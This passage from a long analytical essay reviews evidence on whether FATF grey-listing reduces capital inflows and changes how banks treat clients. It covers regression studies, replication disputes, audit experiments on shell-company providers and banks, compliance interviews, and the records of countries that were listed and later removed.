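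3. Gatekeepers with a reason to react. Fines give banks a reason to pay for checks on their customers. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches, according to Morse's talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Jakobi contrasts the FATF with the Kimberley Process, a scheme run by governments, companies and campaigners to regulate the diamond trade. Venezuela was known to break its rules and never faced harsh sanctions, partly because the scheme could not restrict anyone's access to financial markets.

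4. A target that depends on the gatekeepers. The countries under review have to be competing for something that the market can withhold, which *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* makes an explicit condition. Nershi found that the first blacklist hurt richer countries with large service sectors and left poorer ones virtually unaffected. North Korea is an extreme case, since it has so little ordinary business with foreign banks that they have almost nothing left to take away.

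5. A way off the list. Completing the action plan gets a country off the grey list, but the FATF can't order banks to come back. Morse warned in her talk that market pressure is hard to reverse, and gave the example of companies that were unwilling to return to Iran when sanctions allowed it. If banks stay away whatever a listed government does, reform recovers only its standing. In the invented country that was worth $50 million, and the reforms cost $200 million.

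## Statistical studies of what listing does to money flows

If banks and investors enforce the FATF's standards, a listed country should lose foreign money, and researchers should be able to find the loss in banking and payment records. At least nine groups have looked for it, with results ranging from no effect to a fall in capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP. Together, the studies support a modest fall in money entering a country around the time of its listing, and no reliable change in money leaving it.

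### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and many investors avoid those countries anyway. A simple comparison would therefore show less foreign money going to listed countries even if listing had no effect. A perfect test would require the FATF to choose countries at random, so that listed and unlisted countries were alike on average and any later difference in their inflows came from the listing.

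Most of the studies therefore compare each country with itself at other times, and subtract changes common to all countries in the same period. These adjustments, called country and time fixed effects, account for lasting differences, such as Haiti always being poorer than Monaco, and for worldwide shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis. They can't account for trouble that hits one country around the time of its listing. Haiti joined the grey list in June 2021, and gunmen killed its president the next month. If less money reached Haiti that summer, a researcher could mistake the effects of the assassination for effects of the listing. Control variables such as economic growth and credit ratings capture some of these events, but never all.

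Anticipation can cause the opposite error, because cautious banks may pull back when they read the evaluation, long before the listing. Suppose a country receives $100 million a month before its evaluation, $92 million after the report and $88 million after the listing. A researcher who compares the months just before and just after the listing will find a fall of about 4%, although inflows have fallen 12% since before the evaluation. Both figures are correct, but the 4% is the effect of publishing the list when the evaluation is already public, and the 12% is the effect of the FATF's whole procedure. Studies differ in which of these effects they measure.

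### Bank balances and the replication dispute

Julia Morse's 2019 article provided the strongest early statistical support for market enforcement. She used quarterly Bank for International Settlements figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, the sums that banks owe to parties in other countries. After controlling for inflation, growth, debt and several other variables, she found that these liabilities were about 14 to 15% lower when a country was on the list. Her 2022 book gave smaller estimates of about 11 to 13%.

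Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance reran Morse's 2019 analysis in a 2024 article and found the size of the effect suspicious. The median country's liabilities fell by about 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so Morse's estimate implies that a listing would be worse for a typical country than the global financial crisis was.

They traced the result to missing data. Many countries lack quarterly figures for one or more of Morse's control variables, and the usual procedure is to discard every quarter with a gap. That left 656 of 3,288 country-quarters and ten of 47 listed countries. Some of those ten were on the list in every remaining quarter, so they had no unlisted quarters for comparison.

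Case-Ruchala and Nance then removed the control variables but kept the same 656 observations. The estimated fall hardly changed, which suggested that the controls had made little difference. When they also added back the countries that had been excluded for missing data on the controls, they had 2,680 observations. The fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. When they kept the controls and filled the gaps with statistical estimates, they found a small, statistically insignificant rise.

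The larger sample is strong evidence against Morse's number. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, which excludes a fall of 14%. The comparison has no controls, so it could be wrong in other ways, but anyone who defends the 14% figure has to explain why it appears only in the ten countries with the fullest records.

Case-Ruchala and Nance also tried a newer method, because fixed effects can mislead when countries join a list at different times. A country listed in 2010 may be used as a comparison for one listed in 2014, even though its finances are still adjusting to its own listing. The newer method groups countries by the date they joined, compares each group with countries that never joined, and averages the results. Using data for 2000 to 2020, they found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment (shares and bonds), foreign direct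 investment (such as building a factory or buying a company) or World Bank aid. Some of their simpler models had shown less portfolio money leaving listed countries, the reverse of capital flight, but that result disappeared with the newer method.

Case-Ruchala and Nance's null results make a good case that Morse's figure came from an unrepresentative sample, but a much weaker one that listing has no effect. For quarterly bank liabilities, the newer method's best estimate was a fall of roughly 9%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%. That range includes both zero and Morse's 14%. Few countries joined the list on any one date, so most groups were tiny, and Case-Ruchala and Nance do not claim to have shown that listing has no effect. They then interviewed compliance specialists about why banks might give the lists little attention.

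*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) summarizes earlier studies that also found little effect. Robert Kudrle found that listing had no systematic effect on the share of offshore banking held by 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no consistent effect on total bank claims across 126 countries, though slightly more money left the listed ones. Nance found that listings before 2010 had no apparent effect on exchange rates against the dollar.

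### Payments received and sent

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The data are monthly counts of customer payments between every pair of connected countries from January 2004 to August 2014. After a country joined the list, the rest of the world sent it 7 to 10% fewer payments. The number of payments it sent abroad did not change consistently.

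Monthly data help because whether a country joins the list in February or June has little to do with its economy that month. Collin and colleagues therefore argue that the exact timing of a listing is close to accidental, even though the choice of countries is not. They also registered their hypotheses before the analysis, which makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks best, although their 2016 draft did not yet fully follow the plan.

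Two of their predictions failed. They had expected payments to fall in both directions, and to fall most between listed countries and countries with strict regulators. Only incoming payments fell, and the decline was more likely in payments from countries whose own controls were weak. This counts against the theory that listings work through American and European coercion, since banks in New York and London would then be expected to pull back first. The evidence isn't decisive, because SWIFT can record each leg of a payment separately. A payment from Uganda to Nepal that passes through London may appear as one message from Uganda to Britain and another from Britain to Nepal, so a change of route can look like a change in who is paying.

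The counts also leave out the size of each payment. Across countries, a 1% rise in the number of payments is associated with a rise of only about 0.5% in their total value, and the relationship is loose. As a rough guide, 7 to 10% fewer payments might mean 3.5 to 5% less money. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence that the decline extended to trade or other flows.

The study's dates help separate the effect of the FATF's list from that of the EU's. The EU did not adopt its own list of high-risk countries until 2016, so its automatic checks cannot explain a fall in payments before August 2014. But during part of that period the FATF had an intermediate category, often called the dark-grey list, for countries that had no action plan or were making too little progress on one. The FATF asked other states to consider the risks from these countries. The study's main measure combined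 them with the milder cases, so some of the 7 to 10% fall may be due to listing in a category that no longer exists.

### Investment and other capital inflows

The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They studied quarterly capital inflows, the money that foreigners invest in or lend to a country, in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a grey listing. In separate estimates for each component, direct investment was lower by 3.0% of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9% and other inflows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6%. About a quarter of emerging economies had a quarterly fall as large as 7.6% during the global financial crisis.

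Many things affect capital flows, so a researcher who picks control variables by hand can pick ones that happen to give a striking result. Kida and Paetzold avoided this by using lasso, a form of regression that penalizes complexity and keeps only the variables that explain enough, to select controls from 2,842 candidates. They ran it once to find variables that predict inflows and again to find variables that predict listing, then kept every variable that either run selected. Leaving out a variable related to both can easily distort the estimate. If a country's credit rating fell shortly before its listing and the model omitted the rating, the estimated effect of listing would include the effect of the downgrade.

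This method cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Only about 0.7% of the observations were grey-listings, and missing data reduced the number of listed countries in the main analysis to 28. Kida and Paetzold created synthetic observations that resembled the real ones, which lowered the estimate to 6.3%, but these add no new information about what happens to a listed country. The result also depends on the length of the period studied around the listing. The fall was 4.8% of GDP with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four.

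The dates are another problem, because their table shows 23 countries joining the list in February 2010 alone, when emerging economies were still recovering from the financial crisis. Anything else that affected weaker emerging economies in early 2010 could look like an effect of the list. The table also includes the 23 jurisdictions on the FATF's first blacklist, from 2000 and 2001. That blacklist carried threats of sanctions, which today's grey list does not.

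An earlier study of direct investment found a much smaller effect. María Elisa Farías and Monica Arruda de Almeida looked at 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, seven of them listed, and estimated a loss of 0.3 to 0.4% of GDP.

The most detailed study so far is *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), by Lagarda and Verastegui, two economists at the Inter-American Development Bank. They describe a dataset of 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point between 2000 and 2024. They measured capital flows with IMF data, bank transfers with the values in interbank payment messages from 2010 to 2017, and currency trading with Bank for International Settlements figures. Their main estimate for capital inflows uses 12,846 country-quarters, but 86 countries could supply at most 8,600 in 25 years. They say they used every country available for each measure, so the 86 are probably the countries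 with data for all three. When they limited the analysis to those countries and to 2010 to 2017, the main results pointed the same way but were less precise.

Their first method estimates how far inflows departed from normal in the quarters around a listing. They began with the same double lasso as the IMF study, then used a more flexible version called double debiased machine learning. In this version, one model predicts a country's inflows in a given quarter from factors such as its exchange rate, its credit rating and American interest rates. Another predicts how likely that quarter is to fall near a listing. The researchers train both models on other countries, so that neither can memorise the answer, and then subtract the predictions from what happened. If the first model predicted inflows of 5% of GDP and the country received 3%, the unexplained part is minus 2% of GDP. Listing appears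 to reduce inflows if these shortfalls cluster in the quarters near listings more than the models predict.

Their second method, regression discontinuity in time, tests for a sudden change in inflows when the list comes out. For each country they fit one straight line to inflows in the four quarters before the listing and another to the listing quarter and the four after it, giving the most weight to the quarters nearest the listing date. The estimated effect is the gap between the lines at that date. A country whose inflows were already falling steadily would have two downward lines but no gap, so the estimate excludes declines that were already under way. This method measures only the reaction to publication, whereas the first also includes some of the reaction before it.

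| Money coming in, as % of quarterly GDP | Average change around listing (machine learning) | Jump at listing | Jump at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | −1.8 | −1.25 | +0.76 |
| Capital inflows | −2.3 | −1.43 | +0.86 |
| Currency trading | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.17 (weakly significant) | about +0.8 (not always significant) |

Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall in bank and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, with the top of the range coming from the double lasso. Outflows generally rose, with capital outflows up by 1.8% in the first method, but these results were less stable and weaker at the listing date.

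For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6% of GDP is $130 million to $260 million a quarter. The jump at the listing date would be $125 million for bank transfers and $143 million for capital inflows. Adding these two figures would count some money twice, because much foreign investment travels by bank transfer.

Lagarda and Verastegui also put the total annual impact at about 1.1% of GDP, but this figure appears to divide one quarter's change by a whole year's output. For the same country, with an annual GDP of $40 billion, a fall in capital inflows of 2.6% and a rise in outflows of 1.8% come to $440 million in a quarter, or 1.1% of annual GDP. If the change lasted all year, the total would be four times as large.

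The loss *L* that a finance minister should enter in his calculation is smaller than the missing inflow, because most capital inflows are loans that the listed country would have had to repay or investments on which foreigners would have earned a return. The real cost is in projects that found no finance and borrowers who had to pay more interest, and it could still be serious.

### How well the drop at the listing date holds up

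To test the sudden drop, Lagarda and Verastegui checked oil prices, American interest rates and other global conditions, and found no similar jump at the listing dates. They also reassigned countries to false listing dates 500 times, which produced jumps centred on zero, far from the real ones. They still found the drop when they used shorter and longer periods, and when they left out countries that had been listed more than once, though the estimate was then less precise.

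The researchers acknowledge that they took all the false dates from the FATF's own calendar. The test therefore rules out something that happens at every FATF meeting as the explanation, but it does not test ordinary dates between meetings.

Quarterly data also make it hard to date the effect of an announcement precisely. A country added to an FATF list on June 19, 2026, when the June lists were published, spent less than two weeks of that quarter on the list, yet the method treats the whole quarter as "after" the listing and gives it the most weight. A country listed in October would have spent about two months of its quarter on the list. The study may well have found a real drop near the listing, but it cannot show that the drop began on the day of publication. The SWIFT study is useful support because its monthly payment records can date a drop more precisely.

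Some evidence suggests that money flows react before a country is formally listed. When Lagarda and Verastegui dated the event to the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the drops were slightly larger, at 1.55% of quarterly GDP for bank transfers and 1.60% for capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold found that money began leaving countries a few quarters before their listing. They suggest that residents knew more about their country's problems than foreigners did and moved their money first.

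The losses also differ between countries in the way that market enforcement predicts. Capital inflows fell by 2.5% of quarterly GDP around a listing in emerging and developing countries, compared with 1.2% in advanced economies. Countries more open to trade or foreign capital also lost more. But like the speed of reform, this pattern fits Drezner's explanation nearly as well as Morse's. The EU's automatic checks may also explain some of the losses, since the data run well past 2016 and the study does not control for the EU's list.

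### Whether the money comes back

Removal from the list raised inflows, but by less than listing had reduced them. In the country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, bank transfers would fall by $125 million on listing and rise by $76 million on removal. Across their measures, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that inflows recover 40 to 70% of the fall. They think the rest takes longer because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has to pay to set one up again.

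This is plausible, and it fits Morse's warning that market pressure is hard to reverse. However, the jump on removal may be small because some of the money had already returned. Monaco's removal in October 2026 surprised few bankers, because the FATF had announced in June that the country had substantially completed its plan. A bank that resumed normal business in July would not have added to any jump in October. In the IMF study, inflows fell sharply at the listing and recovered soon afterwards, while most of the countries were presumably still on the list.

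If inflows recover while a country is still on the list, its government has less and less reason to finish its reforms, but if they stay low after removal, finishing brings less reward than the government expected. These studies cover too short a period to show which happens. Researchers would have to follow individual countries from well before the evaluation to several years after removal.

### Development aid

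A listing could also make governments and development banks hesitate to send money to a country. Louis de Koker, John Howell and Nicholas Morris examined this in a 2023 study of 177 countries from 2000 to 2020. They estimated separate effects for joining the list, being on it and leaving it in each of four periods in which the FATF worded its lists differently.

They found that official development aid and World Bank lending tended to be lower around the time a country was listed, and often stayed lower after it was removed. From 2016 onwards, aid was lower when countries joined and left the list but higher while they were on it. It may have been higher then because donors paid for the reforms in the action plan, perhaps with money that would otherwise have gone to things such as clinics or roads. Economic growth was also slower while countries were carrying out their reforms and when they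 left the list.

The three researchers rightly describe these results as correlations. An aid agency may cut its lending because of the same corruption that led the FATF to list the country. They also tested many outcomes against twelve listing variables, with delays of up to two years, and their tables highlight results that meet a significance level of only 80%. At that level, about one test in five would appear significant even if listing had no effect. Some of the aid results are stronger, but a few large coefficients among so many tests are weak evidence.

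Case-Ruchala and Nance found a fall in World Bank aid only when they filled gaps in their data with estimates, and the fall disappeared under the newer method. The evidence so far does not establish a lasting loss of aid, but such a loss would matter a great deal to a poor country, so the question deserves a better study.

### Why the studies disagree, and which results to trust

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Morse, and Case-Ruchala and Nance in their main test, used the total amount that banks owed at a given time, which builds up over years. The IMF and Inter-American Development Bank studies used the new money that arrives in a quarter. Suppose the country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion has $20 billion in cross-border bank liabilities, and a listing reduces its inflows by $200 million in one quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui would detect that drop,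 which is 2% of quarterly GDP. But it is only 1% of the accumulated total, and Case-Ruchala and Nance could not have distinguished 1% from zero, even in their larger sample. Their null result is therefore compatible with a real but modest fall in inflows.

This result is harder to reconcile with Morse's. A 14% fall in $20 billion is $2.8 billion, which equals fourteen consecutive quarterly losses of $200 million. Some countries stay on the list for those three and a half years, but the recovery in the IMF study suggests that losses don't usually continue at the same rate.

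Annual data can hide a short drop in much the same way. If inflows fall by 4% of quarterly GDP in one quarter and then return to normal, the loss is 1% of annual GDP, which ordinary fluctuations may conceal. Several of the studies that found no effect used annual figures. The severity of the FATF's warnings has also changed since 2000, so results from different periods are not fully comparable.

None of this explains why the IMF's estimate is about three times the size of the later one for the same kind of inflow. Both teams used the double lasso on IMF data. The IMF study's focus on emerging and developing economies does not explain the gap either, because Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall of only 2.5% in such countries. The gap may come from how the studies handled shocks shared by all countries. Kida and Paetzold removed changes common to all countries in each year, while the later study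 did so for each quarter, which better separates the effect of listing from shared shocks when 23 countries join the list in one month. Nobody has yet tested whether this accounts for the gap.

The most dependable finding is that after a country is listed, money coming in falls more clearly than money going out. This pattern appears in the payment counts, the bank transfers and the capital flows, under several methods. These sources are not fully independent, because the bank transfers come from the same kind of messages as the payment counts and cover some of the same years. Still, the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

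The best available estimate of the effect's size is 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It comes from one recent study that no other team has replicated, and full replication will be difficult because the bank data are private. Morse's estimate also looked solid until somebody recovered data for the missing countries. The estimates of a 14% fall in bank liabilities and a 7.6% fall in capital inflows are too fragile to use in planning. A government that feared losses on that scale would probably be overestimating the danger, as one would expect from the rational myth.

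All these estimates leave out the governments that reformed in time to avoid a listing, some of which may have had more to lose.

Inflows can also fall without a fall in crime. Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate lawful from criminal money, though they argue that an effect large enough to appear in national totals must include much lawful business. If a listing keeps drug money out of a country, the statistics record the loss in the same way as a cancelled factory investment. Criminals may also move money through money-transfer firms or cryptocurrencies that the bank data do not cover. Kida and Paetzold looked for such diversion in the unexplained part of the national accounts, which rose slightly at the time of listing, but by too little to account for the missing inflows.

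## Experiments and interviews on how banks use the lists

Statistics on money flows don't show how bank employees respond when a client from a listed country asks for an account. To find out how firms treat risky clients, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman, whose theory of stigma appears above, sent more than 20,000 emails to banks and to firms that sell companies. Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance interviewed people who work in compliance. Most firms in the experiments treated risky clients much like safe ones, and the interviewees gave the FATF's lists little weight. Neither project directly observed banks deciding whether to keep a foreign bank's correspondent account, the decision through which a listing may do the most damage.

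### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company does no real business but can own assets and hold a bank account. The FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find its real owner. In practice, that depends on whether the firm selling the company asks for identity papers. The drug dealer who registered a company in someone else's name would look for a firm that doesn't ask for them.

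For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies would check their customers' identity. In 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. In the standard email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, where bribery is common. In a third, the consultant was a citizen of a country such as Yemen or Lebanon who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Further versions cited the FATF's identity rule or mentioned penalties. They assigned the emails to firms at random,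 so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording.

About half the firms in the international sample and 77% of those in a separate American sample never replied. Of the replies, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification at all.

| Email (% of all emails sent) | Offered a company without ID, international | No reply, international | Offered a company without ID, US | No reply, US |
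|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | 8.7 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 72.6 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 53.6 | 10.1 | 78.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 58.1 | 5.7 | 82.2 |
| Cites the FATF's rule | 9.0 | 48.6 | 9.8 | 76.0 |
| Mentions legal penalties (international) or the tax authority (US) | 7.6 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 79.9 |

Some firms evidently noticed the warning signs. In the international sample, firms were 9 percentage points more likely to ignore an email from a client who looked corrupt than one from an ordinary client, and 13 points more likely to ignore one from a client who looked like a terrorist financier. Findley and colleagues call the firms remarkably insensitive to risk, which is therefore a little too strong.

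The firms that replied hardly varied their checks with the client's risk. About 34% of those that answered an ordinary client asked for certified identity papers, compared with 33% for clients who posed a corruption risk and 37% for those who posed a terrorism risk. Under the FATF's "risk-based approach", which means matching checks to risk, the last two figures should have been much higher.

Compliance was worst in rich countries. On average, a customer would have to email about 8 firms there before one offered an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified papers. No firm offered an anonymous company in the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands, which were both on the FATF's first blacklist in 2000. Perhaps the FATF's pressure eventually changed how firms behaved in the places that had the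 most to lose.

The FATF network's grades predicted these results poorly. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared firms' answers with their countries' grades. The grades for customer checks predicted almost nothing, and the grade for rules on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation between firms. Those grades came from an earlier round, before the FATF graded effectiveness separately, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's effectiveness grades would predict firms' answers. It does suggest that a bank which trusted a country's grade for its laws would have learned little about the firms there.

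The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Many governments had tightened their ownership rules by then, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and demands for certified papers fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so compliance may not have actually declined.

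### Asking banks for an account

Many sellers of shell companies are small and unregulated. Banks have compliance departments and much more to lose, so one might expect them to be more careful. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) wrote three times to each of about 5,000 banks and branches, asking to open a corporate account. This time the researchers used real companies, which they had set up in several countries, and meant to open some of the accounts.

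The company's home country in each email signalled its risk. Australia and New Zealand stood for safe clients, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for tax havens, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. The company's past business also varied between emails, from $500,000 to $30 million. Some emails included an extra sentence, such as one stating that the owner insisted on secrecy or that the local central bank might punish a failure to identify him.

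Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Only about a quarter had answered an earlier, harmless enquiry, so most of the silence probably came from banks that don't answer strangers. The Pakistani connection and the demand for secrecy made banks somewhat more likely to refuse or stay silent. Most other differences were small, and a sixtyfold difference in revenue had no significant effect. The 116 scholars who forecast the results had expected banks to react strongly to risk. Banks seemed to simply accept or reject clients, without checking the riskier ones more closely.

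That draft described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk". The article came out in 2025, and *Global Experiment*, a summary on the textbook site Poliscidata, reports that banks did respond to country risk, but that the effects were small.

The two Pakistani entities come closest to a test of the grey list, because Pakistan was on it from 2018 to 2022. But a bank could have turned them down for other reasons. Pakistan also had a reputation for terrorism. One entity was a trust, a form that many people consider especially risky, and the emails disclosed that the other was a company whose registration was unfinished.

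### Hundreds of lists and a file on each client

Case-Ruchala and Nance think banks may pay little attention to the FATF's lists because the banks have better information. They held seven interviews. The first was with a specialist who had worked for both government and large banks, and most of the others were with people at firms that help banks check their clients.

The FATF's lists compete with many others. The United States, the EU and the United Nations all publish lists, and other organisations rate countries for corruption or the quality of their government. A compliance officer in an earlier study by Anthony Amicelle and Elida Jacobsen had 35 pages of list titles with 12 on each page, or 420 in total. The lists often conflict, even on which countries are risky for money laundering.

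Banks also buy profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. One such firm showed Case-Ruchala and Nance how its software connected Yahya Jammeh, the exiled former ruler of the Gambia, to a house in Maryland. A bank that can trace the house to Jammeh gains little from a country list. Staff at these firms said their software took account of the FATF's lists but gave them no special weight.

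The interviewees could well be right about new clients, but their employers sell client profiles, so they had a commercial reason to find country lists crude. Their argument is also weaker for correspondent banking. The New York bank in the earlier example can buy a detailed profile of the Kenyan bank, but would learn little from it about the Kenyan bank's thousands of customers.

Case-Ruchala and Nance also point to a questionnaire that banks use to examine each other before they open correspondent accounts. It was written by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks. By their count, nine of the 107 questions refer to the FATF and none mentions the lists. This omission is weak evidence that the lists don't matter, because a New York bank already knows that Kenya is on the grey list and doesn't need to ask a Kenyan bank about it.

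### How a listing can still change a bank's routine

Other evidence suggests that banks do act on the lists. Maslen (2023) describes automated systems that sort countries into risk categories and update those categories when the FATF publishes a list. It also reports the loss of correspondent accounts.

Even a small weight can matter in a scoring system. A bank might score its clients from 0 to 100, make extra checks on anyone above 60, and add five points for a grey-listed country. A client who scored 30 would then score 35 and notice nothing, but one who scored 58 would score 63 and have to produce contracts and tax returns. If 5% of the bank's clients from that country were that close to the threshold, the listing would affect only them. The software firms that say the list carries little weight and the Monaco residents who complained of new paperwork could then both be right. A small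 group of affected clients would also fit the modest fall in inflows that the better statistical studies found.

Losing a correspondent account is more serious because it affects all of a bank's customers. But finding out how many accounts would have closed without the listing would require a comparison with similar unlisted countries.

### Why a bank's own regulator matters most

A bank has little to gain from checking its clients unless somebody punishes it for failing to. Suppose a New York bank earns $40,000 a year from a Kenyan bank's account and spends $15,000 on checks. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $100 million fine, so the expected fine is $10,000 and the bank's profit is $15,000. When Kenya joins the grey list, the bank doubles its spending on checks to $30,000. It also expects examiners to look harder at its Kenyan business, so it doubles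 its estimate of the risk, which raises the expected fine to $20,000. The account now loses $10,000 a year, and the bank closes it.

A bank with a lax regulator might estimate the risk of a fine at a tenth of that level and see no need for more checks. Its costs would rise only from $16,000 to $17,000, and it would keep the account. The same listing could therefore cut a country off from one financial centre and make almost no difference in another. Likewise, a cloud provider that isn't liable for what its customers do would have little reason to drop a country on an AI list.

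In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank, a Canadian group, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and the group agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion. For years, the bank had not automatically monitored most of its transactions, including many domestic ones. The case gave other banks a strong reason to spend money on compliance, but it had little to do with any FATF list. A bank could respond by improving its software and still keep all its clients in grey-listed countries.

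Experiments offer only weak evidence that firms fear their own regulator more than the FATF. When an email to American sellers of shell companies mentioned the tax authority, offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. When it cited the FATF's rule, they fell only to 9.8%, a drop that could easily be chance. The difference between 9.8% and 7.6% could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that mentioning the tax authority worked better than citing the FATF. In the experiment on banks, mentioning the central bank's penalties made no clear difference, perhaps because banks already know their central bank's powers.

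*Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs* (Nershi 2021) found no significant loss in financial institutions' security prices after newspapers linked them to laundering investigations between 2001 and 2019, which suggests that shareholders worry less than one might expect. The staff have more at stake. According to Findley and colleagues, everyone in a compliance department can lose their jobs after a major scandal. A compliance officer may therefore be risking a career by keeping the Kenyan account, which is worth a few thousand dollars a year to the bank.

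Findley and colleagues think that banks ignored both risk and revenue because their employees follow "organizational scripts", standard procedures that leave little room for judgment. They report that the FATF's president complained in 2021 about the same habit, which he called a "tick-box approach". Managers who fear an examiner have good reason to write procedures that the examiner will accept, and clerks then follow them. A grey listing will change what clerks do if the procedures mention it, but probably not otherwise.

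### A more direct test of the grey list

Emails from fictitious or unknown clients are a good way to find out what gatekeepers do when they think nobody is watching, and researchers could test cloud providers in the same way. The method is much less useful for studying correspondent banking, because a researcher can register a company in days but cannot realistically set up a Kenyan bank to request a dollar account from a New York bank.

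Britain may have created a better opportunity when it ended automatic checks for grey-listed countries at the end of June 2026, since the EU still requires them for the countries on its own list. With access to banks' records, a researcher could compare how British and EU banks treated the same grey-listed countries before and after that date. If British banks relaxed their checks and EU banks didn't, the legal duty was probably a major reason for the British checks. If British banks kept their checks, they may be reacting to the FATF's list itself or may not have rewritten their procedures yet.

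## Reform records: laws passed, time on the list and results achieved

Most governments that the FATF has listed have eventually done what it asked, such as passing laws, hiring investigators and bringing more cases to court. It is much less clear whether this has reduced money laundering, because the FATF measures what officials do and nobody has a good measure of how much criminal money gets past them.

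### The first lists, 2000 to 2006

In February 2000 the FATF announced that it would draw up a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories". It reviewed 47 jurisdictions in two rounds and listed 23, 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001. The four offshore centres that gave in first, including the Bahamas and Panama, left the list after a year. Nershi cites an estimate by Drezner that 73% of listed countries made major concessions. That percentage matches the first 15 alone, 11 of which met all or much of what the FATF demanded. Nershi writes that the eight added in 2001 also responded quickly, but the FATF called for countermeasures against one of them, Myanmar, in 2003 and kept it on the list until October 2006.

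FATF pressure could influence even the wording of a bill. The FATF gave the Philippines until 30 September 2001 to pass a law or face countermeasures. The Philippine Congress passed one as the deadline approached, but the FATF rejected it before the president had signed it, so it went back to Congress for quick amendment. One senator complained, "I thought the Philippines is a Republic, not a commonwealth", referring to the country's status in the last years of American rule. The amended law averted countermeasures, but the FATF wanted further changes and kept the country on the list until 2005.

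Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, stayed on the list longest of the first 15 jurisdictions. It had licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper. The FATF called for countermeasures in December 2001, and a year later the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", which allows the Treasury to cut a country's banks off from American ones. Nauru abolished its offshore banks and left the list in October 2005.

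Nauru is a poor test of what a listing can do alone, because it faced the list and the American measures together while close to bankruptcy and increasingly dependent on aid from Australia, an FATF member. Its record suggests only that 18 months on the list, with no more than a threat of sanctions, was not enough.

Nershi looked for lasting damage by comparing each listed country with a weighted average of similar unlisted countries. In the decade after listing, a third of the countries in the sample had lower GDP per person than their comparison. Some of those losses may have had other causes, since many other things can go wrong in a decade. The remaining countries had no clear loss, yet nearly every listed government had reformed, which suggests that the fear of sanctions prompted much of the reform.

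Developing countries also objected at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that blacklisting was unfair. When the FATF sought the IMF's help with evaluations in 2002, the IMF made ending the practice a condition. The FATF stopped reviewing new countries for the list that year.

### How many countries have got off, and how long it took

The FATF has published its two lists in roughly their current form since 2010. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112 of them, while the other 25 had never been listed. Of the 112 named, 85 (about three in four) had made the required reforms and left the process. These are the FATF's own counts, as reported in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

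The FATF cites these numbers as proof that its process works. They are good evidence that governments finish their plans, but the FATF judges when a plan is complete and lets countries continue past their deadlines, so most countries that want to leave the list eventually will. The counts also don't show how many of the 85 would have reformed anyway.

Ten countries left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026, after a median stay of 32 months.

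| Country | Joined | Left | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 32 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
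| Mozambique | October 2022 | October 2025 | 36 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |
| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 | 56 |

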